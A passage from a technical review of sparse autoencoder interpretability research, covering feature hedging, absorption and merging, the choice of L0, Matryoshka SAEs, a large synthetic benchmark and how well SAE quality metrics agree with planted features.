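| Child fires only with parent | 0.24 | 0.25 | About 0.25 |
| Positively correlated | 0.35 | 0.23 | Slightly less than the hierarchy |
| Anti-correlated | 0.30 | −0.37 | Negative component |

The calculations with and without a bias agree for the hierarchy but not for the other cases. Without a bias, even independent features should mix, because they sometimes fire together by chance. The formula also gives the wrong sign for the anti-correlated pair. With a bias, the calculation fits all four results, although only one of them includes a number to compare against. Hedging in these experiments therefore depends on whether two features fire together more or less often than they would by chance.

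### An alternative to squared error

One remedy is to minimize the average length of the error instead of its square. For the parent and child above, this average is 0.05 with the pure parent latent and 0.083 with the mixture, so the pure latent now has the lower loss. But the unsquared loss can have several local minima, so the *Feature Hedging* post proposed *snap loss*, which uses squared error to bring the latents close to the features and then switches to unsquared error for the rest of training.

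Snap loss removed the mixing in all single-latent experiments and returned the bias to zero. It worked less reliably on larger planted data. In a test with 20 features and five latents, the five intended features fired on about 25% of inputs and were uncorrelated with one another, while the other 15 had random correlations. An ordinary SAE mixed parts of all the other features into its five latents. Snap loss gave much cleaner latents when the other features fired on about 10% of inputs, but it no longer prevented hedging when they fired on 15%.

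It also failed with a parent that never fired alone. In that test, the parent was on exactly when at least one of 14 children was, and a single latent included parts of all 14. Such parents could be common in language, since every noun is some particular noun.

On language-model SAEs, snap loss made no clear difference to reconstruction or benchmark scores. The post suggested that hedging in these SAEs is either too strong for snap loss to fix or too weak to notice, so the result is weak evidence of how common hedging is.

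### Adding latents to find hedging in language models

The true features of language models are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues tested a prediction instead. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, and training then adds a latent for that feature, the old latent should lose that part, and its decoder direction should change along the direction of the new latent. They examined decoders because absorption changes a general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

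The post tested this on Gemma-2-2b, Google's two-billion-parameter language model. The SAE started with 64 latents and grew to 512 in steps of 64. About 40–50% of the change in the old latents lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for a space spanned by 64 random directions. The share fell as the SAE grew.

The paper turned this into a score called the *hedging degree*. The procedure is:

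1. Train an SAE with $L$ latents.
2. Make a copy, add $N$ new latents to it, and continue training both the original and the copy on the same text.
3. For each of the $L$ old latents, subtract its decoder direction in the original from its direction in the extended copy. Call the difference $\delta_j$.
4. Measure how much of $\delta_j$ lies in the space spanned by the new latents, subtract the same measurement for $N$ random latents, and average over the old latents:

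$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_j\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_j\|\Big)$$

Here $P_{\text{new}}$ and $P_{\text{rand}}$ are the projections onto the two spaces. A value above zero means that the old latents moved more along the new latents than along random directions. Because the original is also trained for longer, extra training alone does not explain the difference.

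Chanin and colleagues used $N = 64$ and trained each SAE on 250 million tokens before the extension and 250 million after. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they tested widths from 128 to 65,536. The hedging degree was much higher for narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero at any width. Changing the layer or L0 made much less difference, though BatchTopK SAEs had somewhat more hedging at very low L0. L1 SAEs had less hedging than BatchTopK SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty removes some of the positive mixing, as it did in the planted data.

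They also examined one case by hand, adding a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent came to fire on links to style sheets in web page code. The old latent that lost the most of this new direction fired on "rel", an attribute used to link style sheets and other files. This looks like the parent and child in the planted data, with the old latent carrying part of a more specific feature until that feature had its own latent.

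The evidence fits hedging, but the score has several weaknesses as a measure of it. The random baseline is probably too weak. Activations vary much more in some directions than others, and both the new latents and any accidental changes to the old ones are likely to lie mostly along those directions. Random latents don't, so unrelated changes could also give a score above zero. New latents from a different SAE would be a stricter comparison.

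The trend with width is hard to interpret too. Adding 64 latents to an SAE with 128 increases its width by half, while adding 64 to an SAE with 65,536 increases it by only 0.1%. In the wide SAE, most old latents may have little to do with any of the 64 new features, and averaging over all of them lowers the score even if each latent is as mixed as before. The share reported in the earlier post avoids this problem because it compares each change with its own size. That share also fell with width, but only up to 512 latents.

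The hedging degree also depends on $N$. For an SAE with 8,192 latents, it rose until $N$ was about 250. It doesn't reflect the direction of movement, so an old latent that gains part of a new one counts the same as one that loses it. The score is therefore useful for comparing SAEs trained and extended in the same way, but it doesn't measure how much of a latent comes from other features or identify which feature the latent should have tracked. A score of zero would not prove that the old latents are free of other features, because they could still contain features that the 64 new latents did not learn.

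### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still lack capacity if it can use only a few latents at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied this limit by training BatchTopK SAEs at different L0 settings and comparing each setting with the *true L0*, the average number of planted features active on an input.

Their small test has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature $f_0$ has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features perfectly.

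They then lowered the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, to rule out poor initialization as the cause of any failure. The four latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$ each acquired a positive component of $f_0$ but no component of one another. The $f_0$ component was negative when the correlation was −0.4 and absent when there was no correlation. The mixing grew as the L0 fell further, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the planted features.

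The incentive is the same as before. If the SAE has to leave out $f_0$ on some inputs, a latent that often fires alongside $f_0$ can reduce the error by adding a little of $f_0$ to the reconstruction. A larger test, with 50 features in 100 dimensions, random positive and negative correlations, and a true L0 of 11, shows how strong this incentive is. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the exact planted directions with the same L0 had an error of 4.88.

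Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with lower error. On these data, that method would reject the correct dictionary at any L0 below the true one. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a companion post, describes the extreme case, in which L0 is 1 and the trained latents reconstruct the data better than the correct dictionary despite having virtually no relation to the planted features.

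Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error when some inputs have more active features than the number of latents the SAE may use. The proof assumes perpendicular features and a tied SAE without biases. Under these conditions, a small change towards a mixture of features always lowers the error. This explains why training moved away from the correct dictionary even when it started there.

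But the proof doesn't explain the role of correlation. It requires only that two features sometimes fire together, so it predicts mixing even for uncorrelated features, and the change it identifies always adds a positive component. According to a remark after the proof, the sign reverses for anti-correlated features, but the proof's expression for the slope contains only products of positive strengths, so it cannot change sign. The trained SAEs had biases, which probably explains why they differ from the proof, as it did with a single latent. If the bias already supplies the average missing amount of $f_0$, adding a component of $f_0$ to another latent helps only if $f_0$ is missing more or less often than average when that latent fires.

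Their worked example also has a better solution than the one they consider. Feature $f_1$ fires alone on 40% of inputs and together with $f_2$ on another 40%. The SAE has two latents but may use only one at a time. With one latent fixed at $f_2$, they calculate that blending some $f_2$ into the other latent reduces the average error from 0.4 to 0.154. A dictionary with one latent for $f_1$ and one composed latent for the pair would have no error. A low L0 can therefore favor composed latents as well as merged ones.

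### Too many active latents

Setting the L0 too high causes a different failure. The related post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* compares the two failures using 20 planted features with a true L0 of about 5. Feature $f_0$ fires on 35% of inputs, and each of the others is twice as likely to fire when $f_0$ is on.

At an L0 of 5, the SAE recovered every feature. At 4, $f_0$ no longer had its own latent, and the SAE had mixed it into all the others, which uses one fewer active latent whenever $f_0$ occurs with another feature. At 3, the latents for the ten or so most common features after $f_0$ were completely broken. At 6, some latents were slightly wrong, and at 8 most were badly wrong, but in neither case was $f_0$ systematically mixed into the others. According to the post, extra active latents allow many different dictionaries to reconstruct the data perfectly, so training does not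 favor the correct one.

In the 50-feature test, an L0 of 18 left many latents correct, while an L0 of 5 damaged every latent. The damage from a low L0 was also harder to undo. The SAE recovered the planted features when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually reduced it to 11, but many latents remained wrong when they started at 2 and raised it to 11. This suggests starting high when the right L0 is uncertain.

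An SAE can have both too few latents and too few of them active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data. The latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once. Even these latents contained parts of the 25 features that had no latent, so choosing L0 well reduced hedging but did not eliminate it.

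### Choosing L0 for a language model

The true L0 of a language model is unknown. As a guide, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{L}{2}}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

Latents that share a foreign feature should point in more similar directions. If two otherwise perpendicular latents each contain a component $\gamma$ of the same feature, the cosine between them is $\gamma^2$. In the 50-feature test, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the 50 features were packed into 40 dimensions, which made the planted directions overlap.

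Till's proposed penalty used the same quantity, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ has the same limitation. In the experiment with two sets of two features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ could not have distinguished the composed latents from the planted features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many values of L0. As a separate check, they used sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a labelled concept, on more than 100 tasks. For Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a long range of L0 but rose sharply when L0 was reduced below that range. In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, just above the value below which $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply.

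They warn that $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum, and that it matches probing performance less well at high L0. There may not be a single right L0. On layer 12 of Gemma, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, which suggests that 750 was too low for some and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, performed much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

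For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that an SAE's L0 should be around 200–250. Most of the public SAEs they found on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use have too few active latents. If so, a latent for "French poetry" might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together. Steering a model by adding such a latent to its activations would then change several features at once, which could help explain why steering with SAEs often disappoints.

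The probing results support this for the layers tested, since the task labels do not come from the SAE. The claim is less secure for SAEs in general, because the public SAEs differ in width, layer and language model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves expect narrower SAEs to need a lower L0. For example, an L0 of 80 may be too low for a wide SAE on layer 12 of Gemma but about right for a much narrower one.

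## Features in a hierarchy and latents that stop firing

In the experiments on merging, an SAE with one latent per planted feature recovered correlated pairs perfectly, but it fails when one feature is a special case of the other. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for the word (the *child*) fires only when a feature for the letter (the *parent*) also fires. On such data, an SAE tends to learn a parent latent that doesn't fire when the child is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect *feature absorption*.

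### Two exact dictionaries for one pair

Suppose the parent $f_1$ and the child $f_2$ have perpendicular unit directions and strength 1. The only non-zero activations are then $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, and two different dictionaries of two latents reconstruct both exactly:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent fires on | every input with the parent | inputs with the parent but not the child |
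| Parent latent adds | $f_1$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent fires on | every input with the child | every input with the child |
| Child latent adds | $f_2$ | $f_1 + f_2$ |
| Active latents on $f_1 + f_2$ | 2 | 1 |

The child latent in the second dictionary is a composed latent, like those for features that occur in pairs. In Till's example, a latent for a pair replaced a latent for a rare feature. Here the composed latent doesn't replace any other latent, because the child never appears alone and so needs no second latent. A dictionary with enough latents for every feature can therefore still be wrong.

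Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty favours absorption by connecting the two dictionaries with a parameter $\delta$ that runs from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption):

$$\text{encoder: } \; f_1 - \delta f_2, \;\; f_2 \qquad\quad \text{decoder: } \; f_1, \;\; f_2 + \delta f_1$$

On the parent alone, the latents have the values 1 and 0. On both features together, they have the values $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$ for every $\delta$. If the parent fires alone with probability $p_{10}$ and with the child with probability $p_{11}$, the average L1 is

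$$p_{10} + (2-\delta)\,p_{11}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. Even an SAE that starts from the correct dictionary can lower its loss by moving towards absorption, with no barrier in the way.

The proof allows the child's decoder direction to be longer than one, which by itself lowers the L1. If the directions are kept at length one, the L1 on a joint input is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds, though the reduction in L1 is smaller.

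TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE too. Their planted data had a parent that fired on 40% of inputs, a child that fired on 60% of those, and ten independent features that each fired on 15% of inputs. They set the L0 to 2. A dictionary with a separate latent for each feature would exceed this limit because it needs 2.14 active latents per input on average, while a dictionary with absorption needs only 1.9. At an L0 of 2.14 or more, both dictionaries would reconstruct the data exactly, so reconstruction error would not favour either. For this kind of SAE, absorption looks like another result of setting the L0 too low.

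### Planted hierarchies

The main planted test in *A is for Absorption* has four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an L1 SAE with four latents. Feature $f_0$ fires on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When $f_1$ could fire only with $f_0$, the SAE learned the absorption solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

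The parent latent's decoder direction stayed exactly right, but the latent missed a fifth of the parent's appearances.

Absorption is unusually clean when feature strengths are fixed. When the team let the parent's strength vary around 1, the parent latent often fired weakly instead of switching off, which is called *partial absorption*. With both features at strength 1, the child latent had a value of 1.27 and the parent latent 0.22. The parent latent fell to 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.90, and it was off at 0.75.

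These values fit a simple explanation. If decoder directions have length one, a child latent that fires at 1.27 and reconstructs the child exactly also adds about 0.78 of the parent. The parent latent supplies the rest, so it has nothing to add when the parent's magnitude is below about 0.78. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a similar "soft" absorption, in which a stronger child gradually suppresses its parent.

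Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. In another test, the parent was absent from 5% of the child's appearances. The parent latent still fired at only 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1 when the parent was alone. A follow-up post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, adds that when co-occurrence is imperfect, absorption depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

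Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a different failure, in which a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction. Suppose $k$ children of one parent are active, and each adds its own perpendicular component of length $\alpha$ to the shared direction. With an L0 penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, separate child latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single shared latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared latent is therefore cheaper once

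$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

which is the boundary that Zhang and colleagues derive. It predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 of their synthetic settings. In this failure the specific features disappear from the dictionary, while in absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it, they remain and the general latent becomes unreliable.

### First letters in a language model

A word's first letter is a good test case in a language model because the right answer is known for every word. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word for the model to complete the same way. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier fitted to labelled examples, to identify each word's first letter from the model's activation at that word. They compared the probes with the best latent for each letter in Gemma Scope, Google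 DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000.

No SAE matched the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words. In those with a high L0, the letter latents missed fewer words but were wrong more often.

In one layer-3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

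Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S, far more than removing any other latent did. After the team removed the probe direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the letter information that latent 1085 carried for "short", although the latent for S did not fire. For this one word, the result answers the objection that the SAE's units might be the real ones and the experimenters' labels wrong.

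To measure how common this is, the team looked for words that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the letter's main latents fired. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent affected the model's answer much more than the rest and was slightly aligned with the probe direction. The *absorption rate* is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. It rose as SAE width increased and as L0 fell. The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

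The score misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2b, because by then the model has moved the letter information from the word to the position where it gives its answer.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for language-model SAEs, includes a version without this restriction. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), this version measures each latent's contribution along the probe direction without needing to remove latents from the model. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 with an L0 of 40.

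*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) finds that about half of the words on which absorbing latents fire don't start with the relevant letter, so these latents overlap with the first-letter feature but aren't special cases of it. In the planted test, absorption was much weaker when the child feature appeared without its parent even 5% of the time. Planted hierarchies may therefore be a poor model of absorption in first-letter features.

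The same work finds that absorption accounts for only 19% of the words that a letter's latents miss. Among Indonesian verbs with two common prefixes, absorption accounts for 7 of 327 misses, because the model encodes these verbs' first letters weakly. Low recall in a letter latent is therefore not enough to diagnose absorption.

### How absorption differs from merging

Absorption and merging can both affect the same parent and child, depending on whether the SAE has two latents for them or only one. In their paper on hedging, Chanin and colleagues set out the differences, which the table below adapts:

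| | Absorption | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Squared reconstruction error |
| Latents | Parent and child both have one | One of the features lacks its own |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Gets worse | Gets better |
| Child's component in the parent's encoder | Negative | Positive |
| Child's component in the parent's decoder | None | Positive |
| Relation between features | Hierarchy | Any correlation |

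The last row is slightly too strict about absorption, given the planted child that sometimes fired alone.

Absorption needs an encoder that differs from the decoder, so tying the two together might prevent it. Tying appeared to work in the first planted tests, but a later post, *Broken Latents*, reported that tied SAEs for Gemma-2-2b still showed absorption or something like it. Tying also failed on planted data when the SAE had fewer latents than there were features. Merging occurs under the same condition, so making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption risks merging.

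### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues proposed a different remedy, named after Russian nesting dolls. A *Matryoshka SAE* trains several dictionaries of increasing size at once, each consisting of the first $m$ latents of the full dictionary. Every one of them has to reconstruct the activation without the latents that come after it. In a slightly generalised form that Chanin and colleagues use, the loss for $n$ nested dictionaries, apart from the auxiliary term, is

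$$\beta_1 (E_1 + \lambda S_1) + \beta_2 (E_2 + \lambda S_2) + \dots + \beta_n (E_n + \lambda S_n)$$

where $E_i$ is the squared error of the $i$-th dictionary on its own, $S_i$ is its sparsity penalty and $\beta_i$ is its weight. The original version gives every level the same weight, $\beta_i = 1$.

The pair of planted features shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner level contains only the parent latent and the outer level contains both. If the parent latent switches off on a joint input, the outer level can still reconstruct the input with the child latent, but the inner level reconstructs nothing, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. The L1 falls by 1 at the inner level and by 0.59 at the outer one. With the two levels weighted equally, full absorption therefore lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.63. In an ordinary SAE, it lowers the loss at any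 positive $\lambda$.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on a planted tree of features in 20 dimensions, where each child could appear only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE with 20 latents, the parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. In a Matryoshka SAE of the same size, the parent latents kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the planted ones except for small overlaps.

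The same contrast appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on those names, which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had latents for the individual names and a latent for female names that still fired on all of them.

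The Matryoshka SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b had 65,536 latents, with inner levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. On models of chess and Othello, whose features researchers know, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage over other designs.

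*SAEBench* also found that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts much better than other designs, despite slightly worse reconstruction. The same pattern appears on large synthetic data. The design is now widely used. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists it as part of Gemma Scope 2, the public SAEs for the Gemma 3 models.

### Merging in the inner levels

The absorption rate counts words on which a letter's latent fails to fire. A latent that fires on all the right words but also carries parts of other features can still score well, and the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are likely to contain such latents. Each inner level is in effect a narrow SAE, so it can lower its squared error by mixing correlated features. Chanin and colleagues concluded that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

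They demonstrated this with one parent that fires on 25% of inputs and three children that each fire on 15% of the inputs with the parent. The SAE had four latents, with only the parent latent in the inner level, and training started from the correct dictionary. They then varied $\beta$, the weight of the inner level relative to the outer one:

- At $\beta = 0$, which is an ordinary SAE, the parent's encoder acquired a negative component of every child. This is absorption.
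- When only the inner loss affected the parent latent, which is equivalent to an infinite $\beta$, the components were positive. This is merging. The calculation for a lone latent, extended to three children, predicts about 0.17 of each child for every unit of the parent.
- At $\beta = 0.25$, the two effects roughly cancelled, and the SAE stayed close to the planted features.

The cancellation depends on the children being equally common. When the three children fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs with the parent, the best single value, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight merging of the most common one. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but had not tried this.

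They also tested rebalancing on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, using BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents in five levels. Each level's weight was a fixed fraction of the next larger level's. A fraction of about 0.75 kept the absorption score good and gave better results than an ordinary SAE or an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and a test of whether removing a concept's latents leaves other concepts intact. But higher fractions did better on a closely related test, which removes an unwanted concept such as gender from a classifier of professions, and the team could not explain the discrepancy.

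Bussmann and colleagues had earlier found that absorption got worse when they weighted each level by the number of latents it added, and they recommended equal weights. Their reweighting was much stronger. With their standard five levels, it gives the innermost level about 6% of the outermost level's weight, while a fraction of 0.75 gives it 32%. The two seemingly opposite results are compatible if a moderate cut to the inner levels' weight reduces merging and a larger cut lets absorption return, as in the planted example.

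## Large synthetic tests that combine correlation, hierarchy and superposition

The experiments so far planted at most about fifty features and usually varied one kind of structure at a time. A language model probably has many thousands of features that overlap, co-occur and form hierarchies at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore released SynthSAEBench-16k, a standard synthetic dataset with 16,384 planted features and all three kinds of structure. SAEs also recover these features imperfectly, but the random correlations seem to matter much less than the superposition and the hierarchy.

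### Inside the dataset

The 16,384 directions share 768 dimensions, and the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. For $N$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, this similarity is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N / D}$, so it depends far more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso omit the 2 from the formula, which would give 0.11 here instead of 0.16. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

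Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and only one of a parent's children can fire at a time. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.

Firing rates follow a power law from 40% down to 0.05%. The roots fire most often and the 5,504 features outside the trees least often. An average of 34 features are active on each input. Mean strengths lie between 4 and 5, and a typical feature varies around its mean by little more than a tenth.

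The correlations come from 25 shared factors. Each feature $i$ gets a random weight $F_{ik}$ on each factor $k$, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s = 0.1$. The correlation between the normal variables that decide whether features $i$ and $j$ fire is then

$$\Sigma_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{25} F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

These correlations are very weak, averaging zero with a standard deviation of $s^2\sqrt{25} = 0.05$. If two features each fire on 5% of inputs, a correlation of 0.05 makes them fire together on about 0.31% of inputs instead of 0.25%. By comparison, the five-feature test of low L0 used a correlation of 0.4.

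### Recovery scores

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million samples each, at L0 settings from 15 to 45. Every SAE had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than there are features to learn.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one after another, reconstructed the data best but recovered the planted features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored in between and nearly the same. L1 SAEs did badly on all three measures in a version of the data with deeper trees. The highest F1 of any SAE was about 0.88. Chanin later trained 35 SAEs on the same data, and their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

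The activations contain enough information to do better. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached an average F1 of 0.974, so a linear readout can detect most of these features almost perfectly despite the overlap. The comparison with the SAE is slightly uneven because the probes' score averages over a fixed list of features, while the SAE's averages over latents, several of which may share a feature.

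Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame SAE designs and training, since the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly in these data. That is fair, but a dictionary with a quarter of the necessary latents should merge features whatever its design. They accept this and regard clean recovery by a narrow SAE as the problem to solve. Without a full-width SAE for comparison, however, the scores don't show how much of the shortfall comes from having too few latents.

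The Matryoshka result fits the earlier findings on absorption. The 4,096 most common features all belong to trees, so a design that protects parent latents can help with many of them. The dataset may also favor these Matryoshka SAEs because their innermost level has 128 latents, exactly the number of roots. The version with deeper trees also has 128 roots, so it doesn't test whether the advantage depends on that match.

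Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. In Chanin's set, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose for every type except Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. MCC, which ignores when latents fire, stayed level or rose gently over the same range. Choosing L0 by F1 would therefore usually give a lower value than choosing it by MCC.

### Changing one factor at a time

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the properties of the data separately, in most cases with the SAEs at an L0 of 25:

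| Property | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 256 to 1,536 | With fewer dimensions, explained variance fell for every type except matching pursuit |
| Correlation scale $s$ | 0 to 0.25 | With more correlation, explained variance rose for every type except Matryoshka; F1 fell slightly; MCC gave mixed results |
| Number of shared factors | 1 to 100 | Almost no effect |
| Firing rates | Multiplied by a constant, with the SAEs' L0 scaled to match | Same ranking of SAE types |
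| Spread of strengths | Standard deviation of 0.5 to 10 | With more spread, MCC rose and F1 fell; L1 SAEs had the best MCC at the high end |
| Tree depth | Six levels below the root, two children per parent | Same ranking of SAE types |

More correlation improved reconstruction and slightly worsened detection, as expected if latents merge correlated features. The exception for Matryoshka SAEs seems to come from latents that had almost stopped firing.

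The effect is small, but the correlations are also small, even at the top of the range. The generator shrinks all the weights whenever one feature's squared weights would add up to more than 0.99. With 16,384 features and 25 factors, some feature should reach that limit at a scale of about 0.125. If the code follows this description, raising $s$ through the upper half of the range did not strengthen the correlations, whose standard deviation stayed at about 0.08, and the experiment provides little evidence about pairs as strongly linked as those in the small tests.

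Although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the number of shared factors changes only the pattern of correlations, the formula above shows that it also changes their strength. At their scale of 0.075, going from 1 factor to 100 raises the standard deviation of the correlations from about 0.006 to 0.056. Both values are tiny, which may be why the results hardly changed.

They suspect that superposition and hierarchy, which is itself an extreme form of correlation, mask the effect of the random correlations. The small effect in the table therefore applies only to weak correlations added to data that already contain very strong ones.

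When a feature's firing strength varies widely, its direction stands out, but many of its firings are too weak for an SAE to distinguish from the interference of other features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain why L1 SAEs had the best MCC in this setting.

### Why matching pursuit reconstructs well but recovers poorly

A matching pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It starts with the activation as the residual, $r_0 = a$. Then, $k$ times, it chooses the latent whose direction has the largest projection onto the residual and subtracts that projection.

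$$l_t = \arg\max_i \; w_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{l_t}\cdot r_t)\,w_{l_t}$$

As the number of dimensions fell and the planted directions overlapped more, this type of SAE explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer that it exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

Some arithmetic supports this. If a latent has a cosine of $c$ with the residual, subtracting its projection removes a share $c^2$ of the remaining squared error, whether or not the latent's feature is present. Among 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the best one has a cosine of about 0.23 with an arbitrary residual, so it removes about 5% of the remaining error by chance. In 1,536 dimensions, the best cosine is about 0.09, which removes less than 1%.

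An ordinary SAE compares every latent with the original activation in a single step, so it can't select latents that happen to fit the leftover error. This worsens its reconstruction here but avoids many false detections. As with the merged dictionaries at low L0, the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error is not the one that has learned the planted features.

### Checking quality metrics against the planted features

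Researchers have to judge SAEs trained on language models by indirect metrics. Chanin checked three of the metrics in *SAEBench* by applying synthetic versions of them to the 35 SAEs, whose MCC and F1 were known.

The first was sparse probing, and the other two test the effect of removing latents. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the latents most important for one concept and checks that classifiers for related concepts still work. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender when predicting profession, and measures how much removing that attribute's latents corrects it. The table gives the rank correlation of each metric with the true scores, for features common enough that the SAEs should have learned them:

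| Metric | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

SCR, at its standard setting of 10 latents, also ranked the perfect oracle, whose latents match the planted features exactly, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that a correct dictionary needs only one latent for an unwanted feature, so removing nine more deletes information about other features.

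Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP at all. On Gemma-2-2b, both scores fell during training when the test removed 500 latents, as if untrained SAEs were better. Unreliable metrics could also explain why TPP and SCR favoured different weights for the inner levels of Matryoshka SAEs.

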